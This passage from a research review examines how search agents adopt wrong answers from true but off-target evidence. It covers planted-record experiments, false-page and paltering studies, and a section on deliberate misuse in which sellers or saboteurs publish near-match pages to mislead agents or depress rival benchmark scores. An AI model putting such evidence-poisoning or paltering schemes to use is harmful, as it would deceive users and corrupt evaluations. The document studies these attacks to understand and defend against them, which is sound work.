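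The effect is small even for GPT-5 mini. A gap of four points is about eleven questions, and each model answered each question only once per condition. Inputs with similar documents were also typically longer than those with random documents, by about 11% when there were two documents and 6% when there were four. Luo and colleagues say they cannot fully rule out length as part of the explanation.

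MUDDLE also scores only whether an answer is right. An error could mean that the model took its answer from a similar document, misread the correct one, or refused to answer. The experiment therefore supports the view that similar documents are worse than random ones, at least for one model, but it doesn't show that the model took its wrong answers from them.

### Deliberate misuse

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people could exploit lazy grounding. A seller could publish accurate pages for products that closely match a shopper's request but fail one of its key conditions. Someone competing on a benchmark could lower rival agents' scores by publishing true pages about questions similar to those in the test.

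The product pages seem the more plausible of these. Sellers already write pages to match common searches, and they profit if an agent recommends their product. Suppose a shopper asks for a two-person tent that weighs less than 2 kg. A page could advertise a light two-person tent and truthfully list its weight as 2.4 kg further down. The seller would only need to know the kind of request people make, and a check for false claims would find nothing wrong. It is unclear whether this would mislead agents, because the experiments used questions with one correct answer, while choosing a product involves comparing several candidates on several conditions.

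Sabotaging a benchmark looks harder. The attacker would need the questions in advance, which is possible for public tests, and would have to write pages for many of them. Those pages could also mislead the attacker's own agent, unless its developer told it to ignore them. They would have no effect on a benchmark such as BrowseComp-Plus, whose document collection is fixed. The organizers of a web-based test could block the sites once they noticed them. The pages might also help a rival, as the planted game title did when it led Gemini 3 Flash to Winky. But one set of pages might work against several rivals, because Amiraz and colleagues found that passages that distracted one model tended to distract the others, with rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.76.

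Both schemes depend on a real search engine showing the pages, which the experiment did not test. Zhang and colleagues added their records after Google had returned its results, so Google never found, indexed or ranked them. Their own ranking step compared only a few lines of text with the query. A commercial engine can also consider a site's reputation and the links that point to it, and it may filter out near-copies. These checks would count against ten almost identical pages on unknown sites, but not against the University of Hong Kong's own page about its 2023 appointments.

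## How far nearby evidence changes agents' answers

Zhang and colleagues planted records among the search results to measure how often nearby evidence changes an agent's answer. They ran three agents on 100 questions from each of the four benchmarks. Each agent answered every question three times with ordinary search results and three times with the planted records added, for a total of 7,200 runs. The records lowered accuracy by an average of 5.9 percentage points. Every agent gave the nearby answer in some runs on every benchmark.

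### Accuracy and adoption

All three agents had the same tools and loop, so only the underlying language model differed. Each condition had three runs because an agent's answers vary between runs.

| Agent | Benchmark | Clean accuracy (%) | Augmented accuracy (%) | Adoption rate (%) | Drop in accuracy (points) | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | XBench DeepSearch | 69.3 | 52.0 | 27.0 | 17.3 | 10.7 to 24.0 |
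| Tongyi DeepResearch | GAIA | 66.0 | 57.3 | 17.7 | 8.7 | 1.0 to 16.3 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | BrowseComp-Plus | 27.0 | 19.3 | 36.3 | 7.7 | 0.7 to 14.7 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Humanity's Last Exam | 28.7 | 26.7 | 17.7 | 2.0 | −5.0 to 9.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | XBench DeepSearch | 65.0 | 52.7 | 23.0 | 12.3 | 5.7 to 19.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | GAIA | 59.0 | 53.3 | 22.0 | 5.7 | −2.7 to 14.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | BrowseComp-Plus | 31.7 | 22.0 | 29.0 | 9.7 | 1.7 to 18.0 |
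| GPT-5 mini | Humanity's Last Exam | 30.7 | 24.3 | 15.0 | 6.3 | 1.3 to 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | XBench DeepSearch | 74.3 | 71.0 | 7.7 | 3.3 | −2.0 to 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | GAIA | 62.3 | 57.0 | 10.7 | 5.3 | −1.0 to 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | BrowseComp-Plus | 43.0 | 52.3 | 5.0 | −9.3 | −17.0 to −1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Humanity's Last Exam | 46.7 | 44.7 | 13.7 | 2.0 | −4.3 to 8.0 |

To calculate each interval, Zhang and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from the benchmark's 100, allowing repeats, and computed the drop from all six runs of every question drawn. They did this 100,000 times and took the range that held the middle 95% of the results. An interval wholly above zero suggests that the drop would also have appeared with another set of similar questions.

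Six of the twelve intervals are entirely above zero and five include zero. The remaining interval, for Gemini 3 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus, is entirely below zero because the model's accuracy rose by 9.3 points.

With twelve intervals, one could exclude zero by chance. The standard Bonferroni correction for this would make each interval almost 50% wider. By a rough calculation, only the XBench drops for Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5 mini would then still exclude zero. The evidence for an average drop is stronger. Even if the three agents' results on each benchmark were perfectly correlated, the interval for the average would run from about 2.5 to 9.4 points.

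The losses varied widely between agents. Tongyi DeepResearch lost 8.9 points on average and GPT-5 mini lost 8.5, while Gemini 3 Flash lost 0.3, or 3.5 without BrowseComp-Plus. Clean accuracy would not have predicted these differences. On XBench, Tongyi DeepResearch and Gemini 3 Flash started five points apart, but Tongyi DeepResearch lost 17.3 points and Gemini 3 Flash lost 3.3.

### Adoptions that cost no accuracy

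Adoption rates are mostly higher than the drops in accuracy. On XBench, for example, Tongyi DeepResearch gave the nearby answer in 27.0% of augmented runs, but its accuracy fell by 17.3 points. Much of the difference comes from questions that the agent was already getting wrong. Its adoption rate was 20.7% where its clean answer had been correct and 41.3% where its clean answer had been wrong. The rest is arithmetic:

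- 69.3% of the clean answers were correct, and 20.7% of 69.3 is about 14.3 points.
- 30.7% of the clean answers were wrong, and 41.3% of 30.7 is about 12.7 points.

The two parts add up to the 27.0% adoption rate. Nearly half of the adoptions therefore replaced an answer that was already wrong, so they did not lower accuracy.

The same calculation for all twelve pairs gives an average adoption rate of 18.7%, made up of 7.7 points where the adopted answer replaced a correct one and 11.0 where it replaced a wrong one. Accuracy fell by only 5.9 points on average, so other changes between the clean and augmented runs must have raised it slightly. Some of these were probably cases like that of the video game *Venture*, where a planted record gave the agent a useful clue. Others may be ordinary variation between attempts.

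Adopting the nearby answer can matter to a user even when it doesn't lower the agent's accuracy. The scoring treats an empty reply as a wrong answer, so an agent that gave no answer in the clean run and the nearby answer in the augmented run scores the same in both. But in the augmented run, the user gets a wrong answer that a web page seems to support, instead of no answer. Counting wrong answers and abstentions separately in the clean runs would show how often this happened.

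The improvement of Gemini 3 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that nearby evidence can occasionally supply a useful signal, and the *Venture* case shows how. Questions in this benchmark typically describe their target through several clues, so a record about a neighbouring fact can name something the agent had failed to find. The planted records may have been unusually likely to do this, because the model that devised the nearby questions had been given the correct answers. But a single published case isn't enough to determine how much of the 9.3-point gain came from clues, and the interval for that gain comes within two points of zero.

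### Differences between repeated runs

The highest adoption rate in the table, 36.3% for Tongyi DeepResearch on BrowseComp-Plus, is also the least stable. Its standard deviation across the three runs, which measures their spread around the average, is 24.0 points. If the agent's answers varied independently from question to question, the standard deviation for runs of 100 questions should be about 5 points or less. The three rates could have been about 22%, 22% and 64%, for instance, or 50%, 50% and 9%. Something probably differed between whole runs, such as a setting or a fault in the search tool.

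The confidence intervals would not reveal a problem of this kind. They account for variation in the choice of questions, but every resample uses the same three runs. They also cover only the drop in accuracy; the main adoption rates have standard deviations but no confidence intervals.

Accuracy hardly varied across those three augmented runs, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The runs with many more adoptions were about as accurate as the others, so most of the extra nearby answers must have replaced other wrong answers. By the same arithmetic as before, 28.7 of the 36.3 points of adoption came from questions where the clean answer was wrong.

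Other results look steadier. Zhang and colleagues reran GPT-5 mini on XBench as a control for a test of a protective prompt. Its accuracy fell 12.0 points, from 64.0% to 52.0%, and its adoption rate was 20.7%. Both figures are close to those in the main experiment, where accuracy fell 12.3 points and the adoption rate was 23.0%.

### Timing, format and variety

Three smaller experiments with Tongyi DeepResearch each changed one feature of the nearby evidence. The abstract of *Lazy Grounding* calls the effect "even stronger when nearby evidence appears later or is more answer-shaped", which is more than these samples can support.

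| Comparison | Adoption rates (%) | Difference (points) | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late turn against early turn | 15.0 and 9.0 | 6.0 | −3 to 15 |
| Answer field against prose | 23.0 and 19.0 | 4.0 | −7 to 15 |
| One nearby question against several | 20.2 and 15.0 | 5.2 | −5 to 16 |

The intervals are rough calculations based on treating the two groups in each comparison as separate samples of about 100 runs. All three intervals include zero. Comparing results question by question could give a more precise estimate, but would need data for individual questions.

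For the timing test, the researchers put nearby evidence at the top of the results page in an early, middle or late turn of the search. The agent adopted the nearby answer in 9, 10 and 15 of 100 runs, respectively. If the early and late conditions used the same questions, the statistical significance of the difference between them depends on how many outcomes changed. If exactly six changed, all towards adoption, chance would produce such a one-sided result about 3% of the time, which researchers usually count as significant. If seven changed towards adoption and one changed away from it, the figure would be 7%, which they usually don't.

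All three rates are lower than in the main experiment, where the same agent adopted the nearby answer in 17.7% to 36.3% of runs. In that experiment, a bank of ten records competed with the results of every search, while the timing test placed the evidence in one selected turn. Repeated exposure may therefore matter more than timing, although a different mix of questions could also explain the gap.

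The format test used 100 questions from GAIA. One version of the records gave the nearby answer in a labelled field, and the other made the same claim in ordinary prose. Agents adopted the nearby answer 23.0% of the time with the field and 19.0% with prose. Even if only four questions changed and all four favoured the field, chance alone would make four changes go the same way one time in eight.

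The 19.0% rate for prose is more informative than the difference, because it suggests that agents can make the mistake without a labelled answer. The true rate for similar questions could range from about one run in eight to more than one in four.

Accuracy barely changed in this test, from 60.0% in the clean runs to 59.0% with the answer field and 60.0% with prose. But the published rates imply that in the prose condition the agent switched from the correct answer to the nearby one on eight questions. Since accuracy stayed at 60.0%, it must also have correctly answered at least eight questions that it got wrong in the clean runs. This again suggests that its answers vary a good deal between attempts, or that the records helped somewhat.

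The variety test produced the most puzzling results. Zhang and colleagues chose 100 questions, balanced across the four benchmarks, that each had at least two verified nearby questions. They gave the agent ten records, either all about one nearby question or spread over several. When the records covered several nearby questions instead of one, adoption fell from 20.2% to 15.0% and accuracy rose from 49.5% to 73.0%.

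The adoption rates differ by only about five points, so adoption alone can't explain the 23.5-point gap in accuracy. The gap is also too large to attribute to sample size, with a rough interval of 10 to 37 points. The separate adoption rates for clean-correct and clean-wrong questions fit only if about 72% of the clean answers were correct, which implies that accuracy fell by about 23 points with records on one nearby question and not at all with records on several.

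A clean accuracy of 72% is odd, because Tongyi DeepResearch averaged 48% across the same four benchmarks in the main experiment. Questions that allow two verified nearby versions may be easier than the rest, or something else in the set-up may have changed.

If the accuracy result holds up, it is good news for ordinary searches, which would rarely return ten pages about the same nearby question. Pages with several competing answers might prompt an agent to check what each answer refers to, and might also contain more clues. But adoption fell only modestly with varied records, and it was 28.6% (8 of 28) among questions the agent had got wrong in the clean run.

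### Whether agents would have given the nearby answer anyway

Some adoptions may be mistakes that the agents would also have made without the planted records. This can't be ruled out because the published results don't include the rate of nearby answers in clean runs. The missing rate matters most for questions that the agents answered wrongly in clean runs. It would be easy to measure, since the clean answers already exist and the model that judges augmented answers could also compare the clean answers with the nearby ones.

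Even when the clean answer was correct, the agent might have given the nearby answer on another attempt. A stricter test would count only questions the agent answered correctly in all three clean runs.

Wang and colleagues provide the closest independent check, although they tested language models without a search tool. They gave six open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, 959 multiple-choice questions. In the relevant condition, each prompt also contained one true claim about a different entity, time or place. On questions that the models answered correctly without the claim, they responded to it as follows:

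- 56.8% kept the correct answer
- 29.3% gave the nearby answer
- 12.2% chose "insufficient information"
- 1.7% chose one of two other wrong options

The last figure partly makes up for the missing comparison. The other wrong options were values of the same kind, such as minimum wages from other states or years. If uncertainty alone had caused the switches, the models should have switched to those options as well. They rarely did, so the claim itself must have caused most of the switches.

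OLMo 2 13B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave the nearby answer 72.8% of the time, while the other five models ranged from 16.4% to 26.1%. The rate varied even more between question sets. Averaged over the models, it was 7.6% for a set in which the place differed and 73.6% for a set about different people or things with the same name. These sets also differ in subject and wording, so the type of mismatch may not fully explain the gap.

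To examine the effect of lucky guesses, Wang and colleagues reordered the options on 200 of the questions and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all three orders. This lowered the rate of nearby answers from 27.7% to 18.4%. Some of the correct clean answers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment may also have been lucky, in which case its adoption rates for those questions are probably somewhat too high.

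Those rates average 16.8% over the twelve pairs. The six models' average without OLMo 2 is fairly close, at 20.6%, but the two experiments tested models under different conditions. A search agent saw up to ten records and could keep looking, while a model in the multiple-choice test saw one claim and had to pick a letter.

### Useful results that the records pushed out

Some of the accuracy could also have been lost because the planted records displaced useful pages. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) measured how strong such an effect can be, using false claims instead of true ones.

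Researchers planted one, three or eight paraphrased copies of a false claim in a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, which still included the passage with the correct answer. Agents could search up to four times and saw three passages each time. On questions they had answered correctly without any planted copies, three agents found the correct passage in 53% to 72% of runs with one copy and in 20% to 31% with eight.

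With eight copies, the three agents gave the false answer 70% to 85% of the time when they missed the correct passage and 25% to 34% of the time when they found it. When they found it, the rate was about the same with one copy (27% to 39%), although one agent's rate rose from 27.0% with one copy to 33.7% with eight. The agents probably found the correct passage more often on easier questions, so finding it may not explain the whole difference.

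Besides filling the list, the copies made an agent called Search-R1 search less. It made 2.49 searches per question on the original collection but about 1.9 with eight copies, whether the copied claim was true or false. Yang and colleagues conclude that it stopped once a passage stated an answer. If Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5 mini did the same, part of the lost evidence would be due to their stopping early rather than to the ranking. The average number of searches in clean and augmented runs would help to settle this.

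On XBench, most of the lost accuracy corresponds to agents giving the nearby answer instead of the correct one, which missing evidence alone would not lead them to do. Tongyi DeepResearch's accuracy fell by 17.3 points, and the nearby answer replaced correct answers worth 14.3 points. GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell by 12.3 points, and the nearby answer replaced correct answers worth 12.4 points.

Displacement could still have made adoption easier. In the multiple-choice test, including a claim with the correct answer cut the rate of nearby answers to 0.9%. This test was much easier than a web search, since both claims were short and stated exactly what they covered. But the result suggests that adoption depends heavily on whether the agent sees the right evidence, which Zhang and colleagues' design probably made less likely.

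### One model as writer, checker and judge

Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to write the nearby questions, verify them and judge the agents' answers. When one model does all three jobs, its mistakes can pass from one stage to the next. For example, GPT-5.4 may propose a false nearby answer and then mark it as verified because of the same factual error.

The human audit found that every nearby answer in its sample was wrong for the original question, so the use of a shared model, GPT-5.4, probably has little effect on the adoption rates. It is a bigger concern for the claim that the records were factual, which the audit supported less fully.

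Judging is easier than writing because it mostly means comparing two short answers. The software settled exact matches without a model. Three of the researchers also checked 48 of the judge's decisions, four from each pair of agent and benchmark, and agreed with all of them. Half of these decisions were that the agent had adopted the nearby answer, and half were that it hadn't.

The reviewers found no errors in 24 decisions of each kind, but the true error rate for either kind could still be as high as about 12%. Missed adoptions would matter most, because about four-fifths of augmented runs count as non-adoption. If 5% of those were actually adoptions, the average adoption rate would be about four points too low. The reviewers were also checking decisions the judge had already made, so they may have been inclined to agree.

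Wang and colleagues relied less on any one model for their facts. They took minimum wages from public records and other questions from existing datasets. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 then screened every item. At least one model flagged 266 items, and a person inspected these and removed 64. Two annotators checked a final sample of 150 and approved all but one. Agents showed a similar tendency to give the nearby answer on these better-checked questions, so GPT-5.4's errors are unlikely to explain it.

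### Agents outside the experiment

The agents in the main experiment may have searched less well than they could have. *CORE* (2026), which proposes a search method for such agents, reports that the same Tongyi model reached 62.6% accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus with a simple form of retrieval and 70.8% with a more refined search tool. The model scored 27.0% in Zhang and colleagues' clean runs. The set-ups differ, and the questions may differ too, but the choice of questions alone probably doesn't explain a gap of more than 35 points. An agent that often fails to find the right document has more opportunities to settle for a nearby one. The adoption rates of 36.3% and 29.0% on this benchmark may therefore be too high for an agent with better search tools.

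The experiment also left out the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash are among their developers' lighter models, and Tongyi DeepResearch has only about 30 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to check their questions but did not test either model. They also turned off reasoning mode in the models that had it.

Gemini 3 Flash adopted the nearby answer at low rates, which is some evidence that stronger models avoid the mistake. But size alone didn't help in the multiple-choice test. Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave the nearby answer 18.3%, 17.4% and 24.6% of the time, respectively. All three are small by the standards of late 2026, and the largest ran in a compressed form, so the comparison provides little evidence about leading models that reason at length before they answer.

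No independent team seems to have published a replication with search agents. Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) used a similar method in *DeepStress*. They replaced the search tool with a simulator that writes a document for each query, and separately varied whether the document was relevant, factually correct and from a trustworthy-looking source. They tested twelve systems, including GPT-5 mini, on 400 questions from two benchmarks. However, their irrelevant documents answer an unrelated question from the same dataset, so they contain no tempting answer to the question asked.

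The simulator would still suit a test of lazy grounding. It returns one document per search, so a planted document can't displace a real one from the results. Rousseau and colleagues also record abstentions separately from wrong answers. If nearby questions replaced the unrelated ones, the same set-up could measure how often an agent adopts a nearby answer and how often it declines to answer.

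## True off-target evidence compared with false evidence and misleading selections

Zhang and colleagues planted only records that they meant to be true, so their experiment cannot show whether false records would have done more harm. True records could plausibly do more harm, because they get past filters for misinformation, or less, because an attentive reader can see that they concern the wrong year.

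### The same wrong answer, true and false

Wang and colleagues designed MisleadQA to compare true off-target evidence directly with false evidence. Each of its 959 questions comes with three short texts. The correct text gives the right answer. The off-target text gives a true fact about a different entity, place or date. The false text is a copy of the correct one with the answer changed to match the off-target text.

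For example, one question asks for Nebraska's minimum wage on January 1, 1997, which was $4.25 an hour. The model chooses between $4.25, $5.15, two other wages and "insufficient information". The true off-target text gives the rate for January 1, 1998, which was $5.15. The false text gives $5.15 as the rate for January 1, 1997. The two misleading texts differ by a single digit and lead to the same wrong option.

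Four hundred of the questions are about minimum wages. Another 367 are about facts that vary with time or place, such as who was prime minister of India on a given date, and 192 are about things that share a name, such as two townships in Ohio called Adams.

Six open models first answered every question without any text. Wang and colleagues then looked only at the questions each model had answered correctly, between 388 and 512 per model, because a switch to the wrong answer on those questions probably reflects the influence of the text. The table shows the results for those questions, averaged over the six models.

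| Text in the prompt | Correct answer | Nearby answer | "Insufficient information" | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True off-target text | 56.8% | 29.3% | 12.2% | 1.7% |
| False text | 17.9% | 75.4% | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| Correct text, then true off-target text | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| True off-target text, then correct text | 98.3% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Correct text, then false text | 95.2% | 3.9% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
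| False text, then correct text | 58.9% | 38.1% | 2.7% | 0.3% |

On its own, the false text misled the models 46 percentage points more often than the true text. The confidence interval is about 42 to 50 points, or 30 to 57 if questions that share source documents count as one group.

The gap does not show that the off-target text was weaker because it was true. A model reading a single sentence can check its truth only against memory, but it can see the date in the text. Since the two texts differ in both truth and date, separating the effects would take a text that was both false and off-target, such as one giving $5.85 as Nebraska's wage in 1998. If models gave $5.85 for 1997 as often as they gave $5.15, the truth of the off-target text would be irrelevant, and the visible mismatch in dates would explain the whole gap. That result seems more likely, because Jia and Liang's added sentences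 were both false and off-target, and they readily misled reading systems.

The two error rates also measure different failings. Developers often want a model to trust documents over its memory, and such a model will accept the false text when it has no other document to use. The 75.4% error rate therefore includes some behaviour that a developer might want. The 29.3% error rate is harder to excuse, because a text about 1998 doesn't answer a question about 1997, even if the model trusts the text completely.

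Questions about shared names had the highest rate of nearby answers, about twice the 35.9% for minimum wages in another year. The wage answers may be reasonable guesses, since wages change slowly and a model that isn't sure of this year's rate could use next year's. That cannot explain the results for shared names, because the population of one Adams Township is no guide to the population of another.

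Prior knowledge seems to protect models against both kinds of text. On questions from an existing dataset that differed only in place, the false text misled the models 37.3% of the time and the true text 7.6%. Each model had answered at least 133 of those 184 questions correctly without help. On questions about minimum wages in another state, the false text misled them 99.6% of the time. Each model had answered fewer than half of those correctly without help, and some of the correct answers were probably guesses. Reordering the options to exclude lucky guesses lowered the rate for false text from 71.1% to 55.3% on the sample tested, still about three times the rate for true text.

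OLMo 2 13B, the model that the true text misled most, is an exception. It gave the wrong answer only 3.9 points more often after the false text than after the true one, so the stated scope seems to have made little difference. Excluding it widens the average gap from 46 to 55 points. Yet when the prompt also included the correct text, OLMo 2 chose the nearby answer only 2.4% of the time, so it could evidently tell which text fitted the question when it had both.

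### Adding the correct text

A model given both the correct text and a true off-target text only has to pick the sentence with the right date. A correct text and a false text contradict each other, and neither indicates which is right. The model should still have been able to choose correctly from memory, because it had already given the correct answer without any text. But it chose the false answer in 21.0% of cases, averaged over both orders of the texts, compared with 0.9% for the true off-target answer.

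Most of those errors occurred when the false text came first. Qwen3 14B chose the false answer 51.5% of the time when the false text came first and 0.4% of the time when it came second. Both texts followed the question in the prompt, so the first text was also closer to the question, and Wang and colleagues cannot tell whether being first or being closer to the question mattered. If search agents behave the same way, a false page at the top of the results could outweigh a correct page just below it.

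Putting the true off-target text first raised the rate by only 0.9 points, and that difference is uncertain. In Zhang and colleagues' timing test, adoption was instead higher when nearby evidence arrived late in the search, but that result was uncertain too.

### How far the MisleadQA rates extend

The six models were small and had to answer with a single letter without reasoning first, so they could not write out the two dates and compare them. A model that reasons before answering might do better. But each text made one claim and stated its scope explicitly. Wang and colleagues expect real pages, which are longer and often leave the scope implicit, to mislead models more often than the test texts did.

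*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on 1,000 questions, with and without a misleading hint that supported a wrong answer. These hints are closer to MisleadQA's false texts than to its true ones. With the hint, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got wrong 12.9% of the questions it had answered correctly without it. The rate for false text in MisleadQA was much higher, at 75.4%, but the questions and hints differ too much for a strict comparison.

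However, doing well on ordinary questions did not guarantee resistance to hints. ByteDance's Seed 1.8 answered 93.3% of the questions correctly without a hint, but lost 39.7% of those answers when it saw one. Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model, lost 35.0% of its correct answers. Sun and colleagues also added related text that contained no answer, which changed the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Seed 1.8 by less than half a point. The competing answer in the hint, rather than the extra text, therefore misled these models.

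### One false page against scattered records

MisleadQA gives the model its evidence, and the model cannot search for more. The benchmark *DRNOISE* (2026) measures how a single false page affects agents that can search.

Each of its 100 tasks has a correct answer that no document states, so the agent has to assemble it from records such as ledgers, rosters and compliance logs. One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. A directory matches suppliers to vendor numbers, other entries give certificate expiry dates, and shipping records give scheduled and actual arrival times. Together they identify Brindle Components. A separate set of records leads to the same name.

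The researchers ran every task on two versions of a document collection. Both contained all the records, along with background documents from BrowseComp-Plus. The second also contained one ordinary-looking page that stated a wrong answer outright. In the supplier task, this was a short trade-press review naming Orison Fabrication as the company that had met both conditions. Each search returned five results, each an extract of up to 512 tokens, and the agent could take up to 100 steps.

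| Model | Accuracy without the false page | Accuracy with it | Drop (points) | Correct answers replaced by the false one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 70.3 | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 66.0 | 80.4% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 81.0 | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 87.7 | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 7.3 | 61.3% |

The last column counts only tasks the agent had solved without the false page. It shows that the four strong models moved to one particular wrong answer rather than just becoming confused. Qwen3-32B lost few points because it had solved few tasks to begin with.

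The effect also appeared with other software. In MiroFlow, a different research agent, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 70% to 22%. With keyword search instead of embedding search, GPT-5.4 solved only 23 tasks without the false page, and it gave the false answer to all 23 when the page was present. Ten of the 100 tasks have yes-or-no answers, so any wrong answer to them matches the false page, but these tasks cannot explain the result. In the run the researchers examined most closely, GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer on at least 87% of the other tasks it had solved.

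The false page had a large advantage in form because it gave its answer in one place, while the evidence for the correct answer was spread across several records. In further tests, GPT-5.4 solved 12 tasks in the run that used the standard set-up with the false page. It solved 63 when the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the correct answer directly. When they put all the records for a task into the prompt, so it didn't need to search, it solved 91 with the false page present and 100 without it. GPT-5.4 could usually reject the false answer once it had the records, but a searching agent has to search long enough to find them.

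A small calculation from the paper shows how an agent that solves every task in a clean collection can still fail. Suppose that an agent needs *m* further searches to refute a false page, and that before each search it stops with probability *s* and accepts the page's answer. If it always answers correctly once it has the refutation, the probability that it ends with the false answer is

1 − (1 − s)^m

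With *s* at 0.2 and *m* at 5, this is about 67%. A larger search budget does not help, because the budget is not what stops the agent.

This formula also shows what is different about true off-target evidence. An agent that reads the University of Hong Kong's 2023 staff count of 108 can tell without further searching that the page doesn't fit a question about 2024, so *m* is already zero for the task of rejecting the page. The mismatch in years removes the reason to believe that 108 is right for 2024, although it doesn't prove that 108 is wrong. If the agent answers 108 anyway, it has failed to use information it already had. Finding the right answer, 123, may still take more searching.

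### Why the two accuracy losses are not comparable

DRNoise's drops of 66 to 88 points are more than ten times the average drop of 5.9 points in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The experiments differ in almost everything besides the type of evidence, so this gap doesn't show that false evidence is ten times as harmful as true but off-target evidence.

Zhang and colleagues used real-world questions, and a web page may state the answer to some of them outright, whereas no single record in DRNoise does. The DRNoise researchers also wrote the records themselves, so a model has no prior knowledge of Brindle Components that could contradict the false page. The four strong models in DRNoise started with accuracies of 82% to 96%, while Zhang and colleagues' agents averaged about 50% in their clean runs, so their accuracy had less room to fall. Their average change also includes the 9.3-point gain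 by Gemini 3 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus.

Comparing only questions the agents had previously answered correctly removes the problem of different starting points. On those questions, Zhang and colleagues' agents adopted the nearby answer in 16.8% of runs on average, while the four strong models in DRNoise adopted the false answer in 73% to 98%. The other differences between the experiments remain, and some would have produced a gap even if both had used false pages.

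Adding one page per task to DRNoise could allow a fair comparison. In the supplier example, the new page would truthfully name Orison Fabrication as the company that met both conditions in February 2024, and the researchers would add supporting records for February. The question and the wrong answer would stay the same. If agents adopted Orison as their answer far less often from this page than from the false one, the likely reason would be that the page shows a different month from the one in the question.

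The benchmark has already tested how a page's source affects the answer. When the false page was a trade review, GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer on 84.0% of the tasks it had solved. Presenting the page as an official audit report made no real difference, at 82.7%, but the rate fell to 54.3% when the page was an anonymous forum post. The forum post also hedged its claim, so the lower rate may reflect its wording as well as its origin. A doubtful source thus gave some protection against falsehood, but the university's own page about 2023 has a good source, so that protection would not apply.

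### True statements arranged to mislead

Evidence can also mislead when every statement in it is true and concerns the right subject. Deception researchers call misleading people with truthful statements "paltering". The tent seller imagined earlier would be paltering if he hoped shoppers wouldn't notice the true weight further down his page. A university that publishes last year's staff count isn't paltering, because it isn't trying to mislead anyone.

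In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) automated a form of paltering aimed at language models. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) extended the work later that year in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*. Both papers come mainly from the University of Liverpool and are unrelated to the TrapQA study, which is by a different Hu. In their method, called Generative Montage, language models choose true reports about a news event and arrange them as a series of posts that suggests a rumour without stating it as fact. The name refers to the way a film editor can suggest a connection by placing two shots side by side.

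One rumour was that Ahmed Merabet, a police officer, was the first victim of the attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. The posts placed him at the scene near the start of the attack and later reported his death. The model that read them concluded that he died first, although neither fact shows the order of the deaths.

The experiment covered 1,090 rumours about six events. Each of 14 models read the posts in five separate runs, reported what it concluded from them, and only then saw the rumour and judged whether the posts supported it. Twelve of the models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest rate, at 91.5%, and Claude 4.5 Haiku the lowest, at 42.4%. Within the GPT-4.1 family, the rate fell with model size, from 85.5% for the smallest model to 65.9% for the largest. All 14 models date from 2024 or 2025, so the leading models of late 2026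 may have lower rates.

Several features of the test make the headline rate hard to interpret. The original dataset labelled the rumours "false" or "unverified", so a model that accepted one did so without support from the posts but was not always wrong. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a model might have already believed a rumour and then credited it to the posts. Asking about a specific rumour may also have encouraged some models to say yes.

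However, these problems would affect any set of posts about the same rumours, and the arrangement clearly made a difference. For the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, acceptance was 77.0% with the full method and 26.8% when a single prompt produced the posts.

The claim that the posts were truthful also needs some care, because a language model wrote them from real reports and a language model checked them against those reports. Some of the published examples also come close to stating the rumour. One rumour about the 2014 Ottawa shooting was that the suspect had converted to Islam, and the summary of the posts mentions a reported conversion. A model that accepted this rumour may have simply trusted the report, without inferring anything further.

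### A wrong inference and a wrong match

Generative Montage and lazy grounding both lead from true statements to a wrong or unsupported answer, but the mistake occurs at different points. In the Hong Kong case, the page gives the number 108, and the agent matches it to the wrong year. In the Merabet case, every post is about the right man and the right attack, but none states who died first, and the model adds that link itself.

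An agent could avoid the Hong Kong error by comparing the page's year with the year in the question. Comparing years would not help with the Merabet posts, because there is no mismatch. The agent would have to check whether any post establishes the order of the deaths, and none does. Hu and colleagues propose a monitor that does roughly this kind of check.

One nearby record is enough to cause lazy grounding, because it contains the whole answer. But a misleading selection depends less on any single document. Hu and colleagues took 223 sets of posts that had successfully promoted a rumour and removed the post with the strongest effect on each model. On average, this made the model stop accepting the rumour in only 15.5% of the sets, compared with 4.8% when they removed another post at random.

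Some cases fit both descriptions. One rumour about the 2014 siege of a café in Sydney was that there were 13 hostages. The posts gave a count of 13 people alongside reports about hostages, and the model took the number as the hostage count. One could call this a false link between two reports, or one could equally call it lazy grounding, because the model answered "how many hostages were there?" with the true answer to "how many people did someone count?"

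Repetition creates a similar risk in both settings, because five agents that read the same posts are no more independent than ten planted records that repeat one answer. When Hu and colleagues took a majority vote of five runs, the models still accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of rumours, depending on the model group. A further model that reviewed the posts and all five reports accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%.

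### When the correct evidence is in view

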